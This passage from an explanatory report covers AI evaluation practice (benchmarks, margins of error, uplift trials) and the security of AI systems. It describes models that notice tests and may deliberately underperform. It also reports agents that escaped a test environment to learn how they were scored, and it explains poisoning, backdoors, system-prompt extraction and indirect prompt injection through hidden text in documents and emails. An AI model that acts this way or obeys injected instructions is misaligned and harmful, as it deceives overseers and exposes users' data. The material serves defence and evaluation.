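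Only AI 800-3 is a finished publication, and it is more a report on methods than a set of recommended practices. In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that NIST's AI centre had stopped publishing its research, but the centre released the uplift draft about two weeks later.

### From a question to a test

AI 800-2 divides the work into three parts: defining the objective and selecting a benchmark, setting up and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. It covers the first two parts and adds advice on drawing out a model's real abilities. The network, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote the guide for independent evaluators, but a bank can follow the same steps.

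Suppose the bank is choosing between two models for its lending assistant. It first writes down the decision that depends on the test and exactly what it wants to measure. This could be the share of loan files that a model summarises without an error that could change the lending decision. "Skill at finance" would be too vague. The bank should also record what the definition leaves out, such as files in Spanish. If a task has several parts, the network recommends measuring them separately, because a single score could hide whether a model misreads scans or adds up incomes wrongly, and these problems need different fixes.

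Next, the bank looks through public benchmarks. For each one, it notes what the benchmark is meant to measure and whether that is what the bank cares about or only something related. A multiple-choice finance exam is at best related to summarising loan files. The bank should read some of the items and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. It also helps to know how people do on the same items, since a score of 10% could be poor or impressive. This bank would probably find no benchmark close enough to its task and would have to build a test from its own past files, something the network's guide doesn't cover.

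People could grade 1,000 summaries, but a second language model would do it much more cheaply. The International Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever machines can score easily. A grading model can check whether an income figure matches the form more easily than whether the summary left out the most important fact. The network therefore recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. If the grader misses a quarter of the serious errors, a true error rate of 2% will be measured as 1.5%.

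The bank then fixes the protocol, which is the set of test conditions: the items, the prompts, each model's settings and the scoring rules. It should score both models by the same rules, but whether it should give them the same prompt depends on the test's purpose. If the bank has a standard prompt that it can't change, it should use that for both. If it wants to know the best each model can do, it should put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each. Conditions should also resemble real use, so the files should include the bad scans. All this costs money, and the network leaves open whether cheaper, cut-down versions of a test count as good practice.

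Before the full run, the bank should try a few dozen files and read the outputs, because many surprising scores come from faults in the test. For example, a scoring program set to match "4000" may mark "$4,000 a month" as wrong. If the bank fixes such a fault, it should rerun both models and record what it changed and why.

### How much a score can tell

Suppose one model gets 70% of 200 items right. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

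margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of items)

For a model that scores 70% on 200 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.064, or about 6 percentage points. The model's true score on items of this kind could plausibly be from 64% to 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so the bank would need 800 to reduce it to about 3 points.

If the other model scores 75%, the bank still can't conclude that it is better. The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 9 points if the results are independent. When both models answer the same items, the bank can compare them item by item, which usually narrows the margin.

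The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 200 items are five questions about each of 40 loan files, and a model that misreads a file gets all five questions wrong. The test then effectively has only 40 items, and the margin is 14 points.

AI 800-3 addresses a less obvious problem. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning how well a model does on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so even its benchmark accuracy is uncertain after one run. For example, suppose that a model always gets 100 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 80 right half the time. Its average score is 70%, and the margins are:

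| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 6.4 points | 4.8 points |

Repeating the test quickly narrows the margin of error for benchmark accuracy, the model's accuracy on these questions. It helps much less with generalized accuracy, which covers other questions too, and even with unlimited runs that margin would still be 4.6 points. The bank needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know about future applicants. After a few runs, its money is better spent on more files. The usual formula gives a margin of 6.4 points, which is right for generalized accuracy after one run but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

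NIST demonstrates another way of estimating accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The method is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. Because it uses all the models' answers at once, its margins of error are often narrower than those of a simple average. But it also relies on more assumptions, and the narrower margins can be trusted only if those assumptions roughly hold.

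It can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

An average can also hide how a model fails. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% on word problems about simple tables and about the same on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to another. A bank could manage consistent failures by learning which files the model gets wrong and sending those to an officer. Inconsistent answers are harder to manage because the same application might get a different recommendation if the model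 assessed it again. For this reason, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of agents.

By the same arithmetic, the bank would have to see how its officers handle about 290 errors to know their catch rate to within 5 percentage points. Only 2% of files contain serious errors, so the officers would have to review more than 14,000 files to encounter that many. The bank should therefore rely on planted errors, provided they resemble the ones the assistant makes.

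The last step is to report the results. At a minimum, the bank should state:

- the exact version of each model and the dates of the test
- the prompts, settings and scoring rules
- the number of items and runs
- the margin, and which kind of accuracy it refers to
- anything that the evaluators changed after seeing early results

In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also explain why they chose their methods and what they gave up by choosing them. They think evaluators can do this even in fields such as health care, where the data and results have to stay private.

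### Experiments with people

A benchmark can show that a model answers laboratory questions better than experts do, but not whether a novice using the model will succeed in a laboratory. In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or with what they would otherwise use, usually an internet search. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

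These studies need many people. Suppose that 20% of novices can do a task without AI, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 35%. The usual formula, with p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates, is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 sets the study's power at 80%, which means it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. With these success rates, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or just over 135, so the study needs 136 people per group and 272 in all. Smaller effects require much larger groups. To detect a rise half as large, from 20% to 27.5%, the study would need about 500 people per group.

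The number of people is only one part of the design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes four standards from older research on experiments and adds a fifth, on transparency and repeatability. For the first four, researchers have to ask whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the tasks measure what the study is about, and whether the result would hold for other people and places.

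AI brings its own difficulties, because the product being tested can change during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The solutions they document include shared task libraries and test systems that track versions.

### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in biology with potential for misuse. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had internet access but no AI.

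The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no written instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the draw.

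The results are more credible because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio, also had no authority over the design, though each had a representative on the advisory board.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone managed it in either group.

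| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Central tasks, pooled statistical estimate | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks after seeing how few people had finished. The pooled estimates are more sensitive than the registered outcome but less rigorous.

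AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a test that looked only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Testing several tasks weakens this evidence, because it makes a chance finding more likely, and so does leaving out people who dropped out, because it can make two random groups unlike each other. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people got through with AI than without it.

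### What the null result rules out

The trial rules out a very large effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, a difference of about 22 percentage points. A standard calculation from the actual counts puts the effect of AI between a 10-point decrease and a 7-point increase in the completion rate.

The success rate could still have doubled, since the interval for the ratio runs up to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This matters for severe risks, where the ratio is more important than the difference in percentage points. In the earlier example of gangs attacking water companies, a model that raised the success rate from 1% to 3% tripled the number of successful attacks, and a trial of this size would have almost no chance of detecting that increase.

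The models are also 18 months old. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so the results mostly describe even older models. Today's models are far more capable, and people have had longer to learn how to use them. A developer would be misusing the trial if it cited it in December 2026 as evidence that its new model gives novices no real help.

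It is hard to say which way the artificial conditions bias the result. Real attackers could work for longer than eight weeks and get help from each other. But they would also have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials and carry out the whole process, while the trial's participants did separate, simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

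The trial is still useful, particularly as a caution against inferring risk directly from benchmark scores. The models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but they made at most a modest difference to how novices performed in the laboratory.

### Leaked items and NIST's held-back data

If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can get them right from memory. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions of some kind that it hasn't seen before, and 50 of the benchmark's 200 questions have leaked into its training data. It gets those 50 right, plus 60% of the other 150, so it scores 140 out of 200, or 70%. The 6-point margin of error doesn't account for the leak, because it covers only chance variation in which questions were picked.

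Evaluators can look for leaks by writing new items of the same kind and checking whether the score drops. They can also keep the items or the answers private from the start. NIST took the second approach with AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform it launched in July 2026. AITE grades models in selected areas on data that only the platform has, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE will begin with large vision-language models, which work with both images and text.

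Outsiders can't check held-back questions for faults, as they can with a public benchmark, so they have to trust NIST that the questions are sound. Secrecy also protects the test less if developers can submit many versions of a model and see a score each time, because they can keep whatever change raised it. Limiting the number of submissions would help.

A private test can also measure the wrong skills. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. When the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most of them but grew on a few. The gap can grow if a private test gives more credit to skills that customers don't need. Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's relationships by hand and present it as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak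 evidence about the real market. But the mechanism is plausible, and a bank shouldn't assume that a model with a high score on a private test will suit its loan officers.

### Weak elicitation

A model can often do more than it shows in a quick test. AI 800-1 recommends using methods such as better prompts and extra tools to bring out its full abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. Evaluators who skip this step may report that a model can't do something when it refused, misunderstood the question or ran out of time.

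Evaluators can also overestimate a model's performance. If they try 20 equally good prompts on the same items and report the best result, luck alone will probably put it several points above the model's true level. The International Network recommends documenting every round of changes. As a further precaution, evaluators can choose the prompt on one set of items and measure the score on another.

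The novices in the biology trial may have got less out of the models than more skilled users would have. Some hardly used AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The trial can't show how much of the gap between benchmark scores and the novices' results came from the models and how much from the users.

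The right amount of elicitation depends on the decision the test will inform. The lending bank should test the assistant with its own officers, working as they normally do. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what a skilled and patient user could do with it, so a trial with novices can't be its only test.

### Models that notice the test

Tests are often recognisable because they have tidy questions, invented company names and conveniently timed temptations to misbehave. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also deliberately do worse, for instance if it had learned in training that a high score on dangerous skills leads to restrictions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to testers sometimes included a statement that it suspected a test.

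If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even 10,000 test items will give a precise but wrong estimate of how it behaves elsewhere. This matters little when testing how well a model reads loan forms, because the model has no obvious reason to hold back, but it can invalidate a test of whether an agent deceives its users. The International Network's guide doesn't cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, so evaluators will find little help there.

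Evaluators can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by building test cases from records of real use. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

An agent can also attack the test itself. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent that learns this can work toward a high score instead of doing the task. Evaluators of capable agents therefore have to keep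 the scoring code where the agents can't access it and check the logs when a result is unexpectedly good. PYMNTS links the break-in to renewed calls for more realistic test environments that models can't easily manipulate.

### Test scenarios unlike real use

Choong and colleagues, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, suspect that unrealistic scenarios explain part of the gap between laboratory results and results in use. Developers often begin with a toy problem and clean data, partly because real data in fields like banking is too sensitive to share. The cases the model has to handle in use are messier.

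Their remedy is to start from how organisations actually use AI. They asked specialists in financial services to fill in a worksheet on each use, covering the users, the intended outcomes, the possible harms and the measures of success. The result was a set of six uses, including writing credit memos and helping with reports of suspicious transactions. A language model then expanded these into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed its work at each of three stages. The lending bank could use the worksheet now. But nobody has yet shown that tests built this way predict performance at work any better than other tests. A language model that writes the scenarios may also leave out the oddities that make real cases hard.

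NIST had already tried a broader kind of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The pilot combined ordinary model testing with red-teaming and field testing, in which people use a system much as they would in daily life. Five organisations took part, according to NIST, which published the results in November 2025. A NIST official told GovCIO Media that the pilot concentrated on language models because so many organisations urgently needed to understand them (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

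The ARIA team combined experts' annotations of the conversations with feedback from the people who had held them. It then arranged the results in what NIST (2025) calls CoRIx measurement trees, which have a summary score at the top and more specific measurements on the branches below. If the lending bank used one, an executive could see a middling overall score and follow the branches down to find that the assistant did well in model testing but badly with hurried officers.

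Each organisation can customise its tree, which makes the tree useful to that organisation but harder to compare with others. Two banks with identical data could get different overall scores if one gives field testing half the weight and the other gives it a tenth. Readers should therefore look at the branches before the overall score. The pilot involved five organisations, so it mainly tested the procedure and can't show how often language models fail in use.

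The August 2026 draft of AI 200-2 leaves the choice of tests to each organisation. Corporate Compliance Insights describes four stages of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), in which an organisation sets its objectives, decides what to measure and how, runs the tests, and then questions what the evidence means. It warns compliance staff against trying to show that a system has "passed TEVV", because a passing score can create unwarranted confidence.

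The lending bank would learn the most from a field test at the workload it expects after launch, with four officers each handling 20 files a day. A trial with ten officers each reading eight files a day would be little help in predicting whether those four will still be checking carefully in six months.

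## Securing AI systems against attack

A bank can test its lending assistant on thousands of ordinary files without learning how it responds to an applicant who tries to fool it. An applicant could upload a bank statement containing an instruction to recommend approval, written in white text on a white background. The loan officer wouldn't see the instruction, but the model would process it. Strong passwords and regular software updates don't stop this kind of attack, so governments have written separate guidance on attacks that exploit how models learn and respond.

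### Types of attack

NIST's reference work on attacks against AI systems is a taxonomy that it revises every year or two. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. An attacker may want to stop the system working, make it give wrong results, extract private information or, with generative AI, get past the limits on misuse.

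In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. Developers collect far more text from the web than anyone could read, and some training sets are lists of web addresses. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can put different content at the same address. A model trained on poisoned data may have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular word. Researchers have found backdoors that survived both further training by a customer and extra safety training, so a customer such as a bank can't assume that adapting a model to its own files will remove one.

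In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers have made image models classify stop signs as speed limit signs. At a bank, the input might be a forged payslip that a fraud-detection model classifies as real. Developers can train a model to resist such inputs, but this often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones.

In extraction, the attacker works out confidential information from a model's answers. The target may be the training data, details of the model itself, or the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions from the developer or deployer. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a few fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for some models. A deployer therefore shouldn't put a password in one. (Stealing the whole model from the developer's computers is a different problem, and one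 of the severe risks that developers have to manage.)

In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the deployer's. People call this jailbreaking when the aim is to get forbidden output. Jailbreaking works partly because developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a user can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than general training does, so a model may answer a request in an unusual form that it would refuse in a common one.

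The white text in the bank statement is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are placed in material that the model reads during a task. A language model processes its instructions and this material as one stream of text and has no certain way to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models don't yet have an equally reliable fix. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, and the victim is often its user.

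Developers can train models to trust some sources of instructions over others, mark outside text as untrusted, or have a second model look for injections. These measures all help, but none gives full protection. A detector that is itself a language model may be fooled by the same text as the model it protects, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk that both fail, as it did with the bank's software and loan officers. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what the model can do when they do.

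Agents make this more urgent because they can act on what they read. The 2025 edition had only a short section on them and described research on their security as at an early stage. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are due by 18 December. The 2025 edition already gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Deployers can use these codes to ask a supplier which attacks it has tested for, because two companies can mean different things by "prompt injection".

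### The UK code, from design to end of life

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the work of defending AI systems against attack among developers, "system operators" (deployers) and "data custodians", who control the permissions and integrity of the data. Its thirteen principles, each with several provisions, cover five phases of a system's life.

In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring a requirement, but it can't then honestly claim to follow the code.

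| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design, threats, human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems (developers and operators) | Build in ways for people to oversee the system (developers, operators or both) |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Put every system through a security assessment before release (developers) | Use independent security testers (developers and operators) |
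| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | Tell users where and how their data will be used and stored (operators) | Support users during and after a security incident (developers and operators) |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | Log what the system and its users do (operators) | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour (operators) |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring a system (developers and operators) | None |

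In the design phase, before deciding to build, the developer or operator writes down the problem it wants to solve, the security risks that AI would bring and how it would reduce those risks. It also models threats by working out who might attack the system and how, and repeats this whenever a setting changes. A developer has to manage the risk of unneeded features, such as a model's ability to read images in a product that handles only text.

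If a developer finds a threat that it can't resolve, it must tell the operator, and the operator must tell the users. Prompt injection is currently such a threat. A supplier that follows the code must therefore warn customers about it when selling them an email assistant, and those customers must pass the warning on when they give the assistant to their staff.

The code only recommends building in the means for human oversight. But if an organisation counts oversight as one of its safeguards, it must develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. The lending bank relied on its officers to catch errors, so the code would have required it to check that its screens and software helped them do so.

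Most of the provisions aimed at particular attacks come in the development phase. Developers that offer outside access to a model have to apply controls against extraction, such as a limit on each customer's requests. They also have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, to guard against tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so a customer can check that it has received the original. To help deal with poisoning, developers have to record where they got public training data and how they used it, and they should note the address of each page and the time they collected it. If someone later reports that a site was serving malicious text in March, the developer can use these records to find out whether it copied the site that month, although the records don't prevent poisoning.

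Operators have duties in this phase too. If they choose a poorly documented model, they have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with users. Developers and operators also have to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, which is a heavy demand for a small firm. Some commenters on the draft code warned that the market might not have enough skilled people to do this.

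The only principle for deployment requires operators to give users guidance on appropriate use, including the system's limitations and how it is likely to fail, and to tell them about security updates. An outside developer must give the operator the information needed to do this.

During maintenance, developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have a plan for when they can't. They should also treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. This is sensible, because a change that makes a model more helpful can also make it easier to hijack, but it is only a recommendation. A bigger weakness is that operators must collect logs but are only advised to analyse them, so a company could meet every requirement and still go a year without noticing an intruder recorded in its logs.

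The end-of-life principle also covers handing a model or its training data over to another company. The original owner has to involve the data custodians and dispose of the assets securely, so that a security problem in the old system doesn't carry over to the new one.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The UK government developed the code from guidelines on secure AI development that the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published with partners in other countries in November 2023. Those guidelines covered four stages, ending with operation and maintenance, and were mainly for companies that provide AI systems. The government kept the approach of building security in from the start, and mainly added a division of duties by role and a distinction between requirements and recommendations.

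The UK government published a draft of the code for comment in May 2024, with 12 principles. According to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), the draft received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and turn it into a global standard. Support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. The government then added a thirteenth principle, on end of life. It also replaced the term "data controller", which has a different meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian".

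Respondents were much less favourable about the level of detail. Only 45% said the draft gave organisations enough, 32% said it didn't and the rest didn't know. The government wrongly described the 45% as a majority. It decided against adding more provisions, citing the level of support and its wish not to make the code prescriptive. It commissioned an implementation guide from Kainos, an IT company, which suggests steps for each provision. A small firm will probably find the guide more useful than the code. Some respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory, but the government decided to concentrate on the standard.

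It took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose standards are free to read and whose process it thought was usually fast. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December, then announced the standard on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

The status of the text changed more than its content. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved the new version. These bodies adopt European standards as their own. The standard still has 13 principles. The trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) says that ETSI matched them to the life-cycle stages in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, and that the UK government would soon update its code to match EN 304 223.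 In the meantime, a buyer writing a contract should name either the UK code or EN 304 223, with its version number.

techUK reported in January that ETSI was still developing a method for assessing conformity. Until auditors share such a method, two of them could disagree about whether the same threat model meets the standard, so the credibility of a supplier's claim to conform depends on the evidence it is willing to show.

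EN 304 223 also isn't a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. A provider of such a system, for example a recruitment tool, can use the standard to organise its work on this requirement, but probably can't rely on the standard for the presumption of conformity.

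### The US counterparts

The United States has no direct equivalent of the UK code. Instead, NIST has been adapting its existing cyber security documents to AI, which suits organisations that already use them.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The UK code does not cover the last two. A hospital that has no AI systems could still use the profile to prepare for better-written phishing emails. NIST issued it in December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft" whose structure can still change, so companies can take ideas from it but would be unwise to write it into a contract.

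The second project is a set of control overlays, which NIST proposed in August 2025. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay selects the ones that matter for a particular kind of system and explains how to adapt them. The proposal had separate overlays for predictive AI, such as a credit-scoring model, and for agents. A credit-scoring model can't take actions such as sending an email, so the main concerns are its training data and the inputs that applicants can manipulate. For an agent, the controls on accounts and permissions matter most. The catalogue already has a control that limits each account to the access it needs, but somebody has to decide what access an agent needs when it chooses its own steps.

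Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so the overlays, once finished, could affect agencies and their suppliers sooner than the profile does.

### An office assistant with access to email

In 2026 CISA and agencies in partner countries also published a joint guide for organisations that want to adopt agents. The UK code and NIST's taxonomy are enough to work through a simple case. Suppose an accountancy firm with 40 staff buys an assistant that reads each person's email, summarises it and sends replies. The supplier is the developer, the firm is the operator and the staff are the users.

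Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that requires the attacker to know only one person's email address. The attacker sends that person a message about an invoice, with hidden text that instructs their AI assistant to find the firm's tax files and forward them. In another attack they describe, the hidden text also makes the assistant send the same message to everyone in the user's contacts, so the attack spreads as a worm.

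Under the code, the firm may grant only the permissions that the assistant needs for its work, after assessing their risk. The code has no list of suitable permissions for an email assistant, but the firm could reasonably choose these:

| Action | Allowed? | Human approval | What the firm logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's own inbox | Yes | No | Which messages the assistant opened |
| Read payroll files or other people's mail | No | | Any attempt |
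| Draft a reply | Yes | No | The draft and the messages behind it |
| Send to a colleague | Yes, up to five an hour | Only with an attachment | Text and recipient |
| Send outside the firm | Yes | Always | Text, recipient and who approved it |
| Open web links or load images from the web | No | | Any attempt |
| Delete mail, set up forwarding or change settings | No | | Any attempt |

The ban on web links is useful because an assistant can leak data without sending any email. If it opens a web address that contains a client's tax number, whoever runs that website receives the number, even if outgoing messages are blocked.

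It would also be a mistake to let the assistant reply to outsiders on its own, because a reply to a malicious message goes straight to the attacker. Messages to colleagues are safer but could still spread a worm, so the firm limits their number.

If people have to approve too many messages, they will soon click "yes" without reading, which makes the safeguard useless. If each person's assistant sends 30 messages a day, approving all of them would mean 1,200 decisions a day across the firm. If ten of the 30 go outside the firm, following the table would reduce this to 400, or ten each, plus a few for attachments. Ten is still a lot on a busy day. The firm relies on these approvals as a safeguard, so the code requires it to verify the measures that support them. It could send staff harmless test emails with hidden instructions and count how many of the resulting messages staff approve.

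The approval screen should show the recipient, text and attachments taken directly from the outgoing message. If it showed the assistant's description instead, a hijacked assistant could describe the tax files as a meeting confirmation.

The firm can also use one model to read messages and another to act on them. The first model, which has no access to any tools, reads each incoming message and fills in a short form by choosing from fixed options, such as "invoice", "meeting request" or "other". The second model sees only the form and files the message. The hidden text can still make the first model choose the wrong option, but it can't pass on an instruction to forward the tax files, because the form accepts only the fixed options. This works well for sorting mail but is much less useful for drafting replies, because the second model hasn't read the message.

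The firm is required to keep logs. They should record what the assistant read before each action as well as the action itself, so that after an incident investigators can trace which message carried the instruction. The logs will contain clients' private business, so the firm has to protect them. It should also keep them where the assistant can't read or change them.

Even with these measures, hidden text could make the assistant give the wrong bank account number when it summarises an invoice. The assistant sends nothing, so no approval screen appears, and the employee pays the attacker. The best safeguard is for staff to ring the supplier on a number they already have before paying into a new account. The firm should include both the risk and this check in the guidance on limitations that the code requires it to give users.

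The code requires little of users. They have to protect sensitive data, and their employer has to make sure they know about the latest AI security threats. This division is fair because employees can't see white text on a white background, but the firm and the supplier can limit what happens when the assistant reads it.

### NIST's proof about fixed defences

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who also led the work on the taxonomy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

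The proof assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and that a policy divides all possible prompts into allowed and blocked ones. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can be any length, so there are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the start of a blocked prompt creates another one.

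The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can print this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them.
3. Somebody could then write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
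4. That program would be short. It has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits if n is a million). The rest of the program, including the checker, stays the same length however large n is. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A program shorter than n bits would therefore have printed a prompt that no such program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

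The theorem shows that every checker misses some truths about blocked prompts. It doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The truths in the proof are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, which doesn't indicate whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks these prompts. A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, because nobody can jailbreak it, though its checker misses as many truths as any other. A proof that rules out robust defences would need more assumptions, for example that the system has to answer a wide range of useful questions and that attackers can disguise a harmful request as one of them.

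Real systems limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev's second theorem covers such systems, but it is even weaker than the first. A length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of good and bad ones could exist in principle, though nobody could write it. The contradiction in step 5 can also disappear. A prompt of a million tokens is about four million characters, so a program that contains the text can print it with about 4 megabytes. The search program in step 3 has to contain the filter, and a filter built on a language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. The search program would therefore be about 4,000 times longer than a program that contains the prompt, so there would be no contradiction if it found one.

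NIST's conclusion is probably still right about the systems people use today, but the evidence for it comes from experience. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning methods have no proofs of security like those in modern cryptography, and that developers adopt defences because they seem to work. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. Even without the theorem, these are reasons to doubt a supplier that advertises an "unbreakable" filter.

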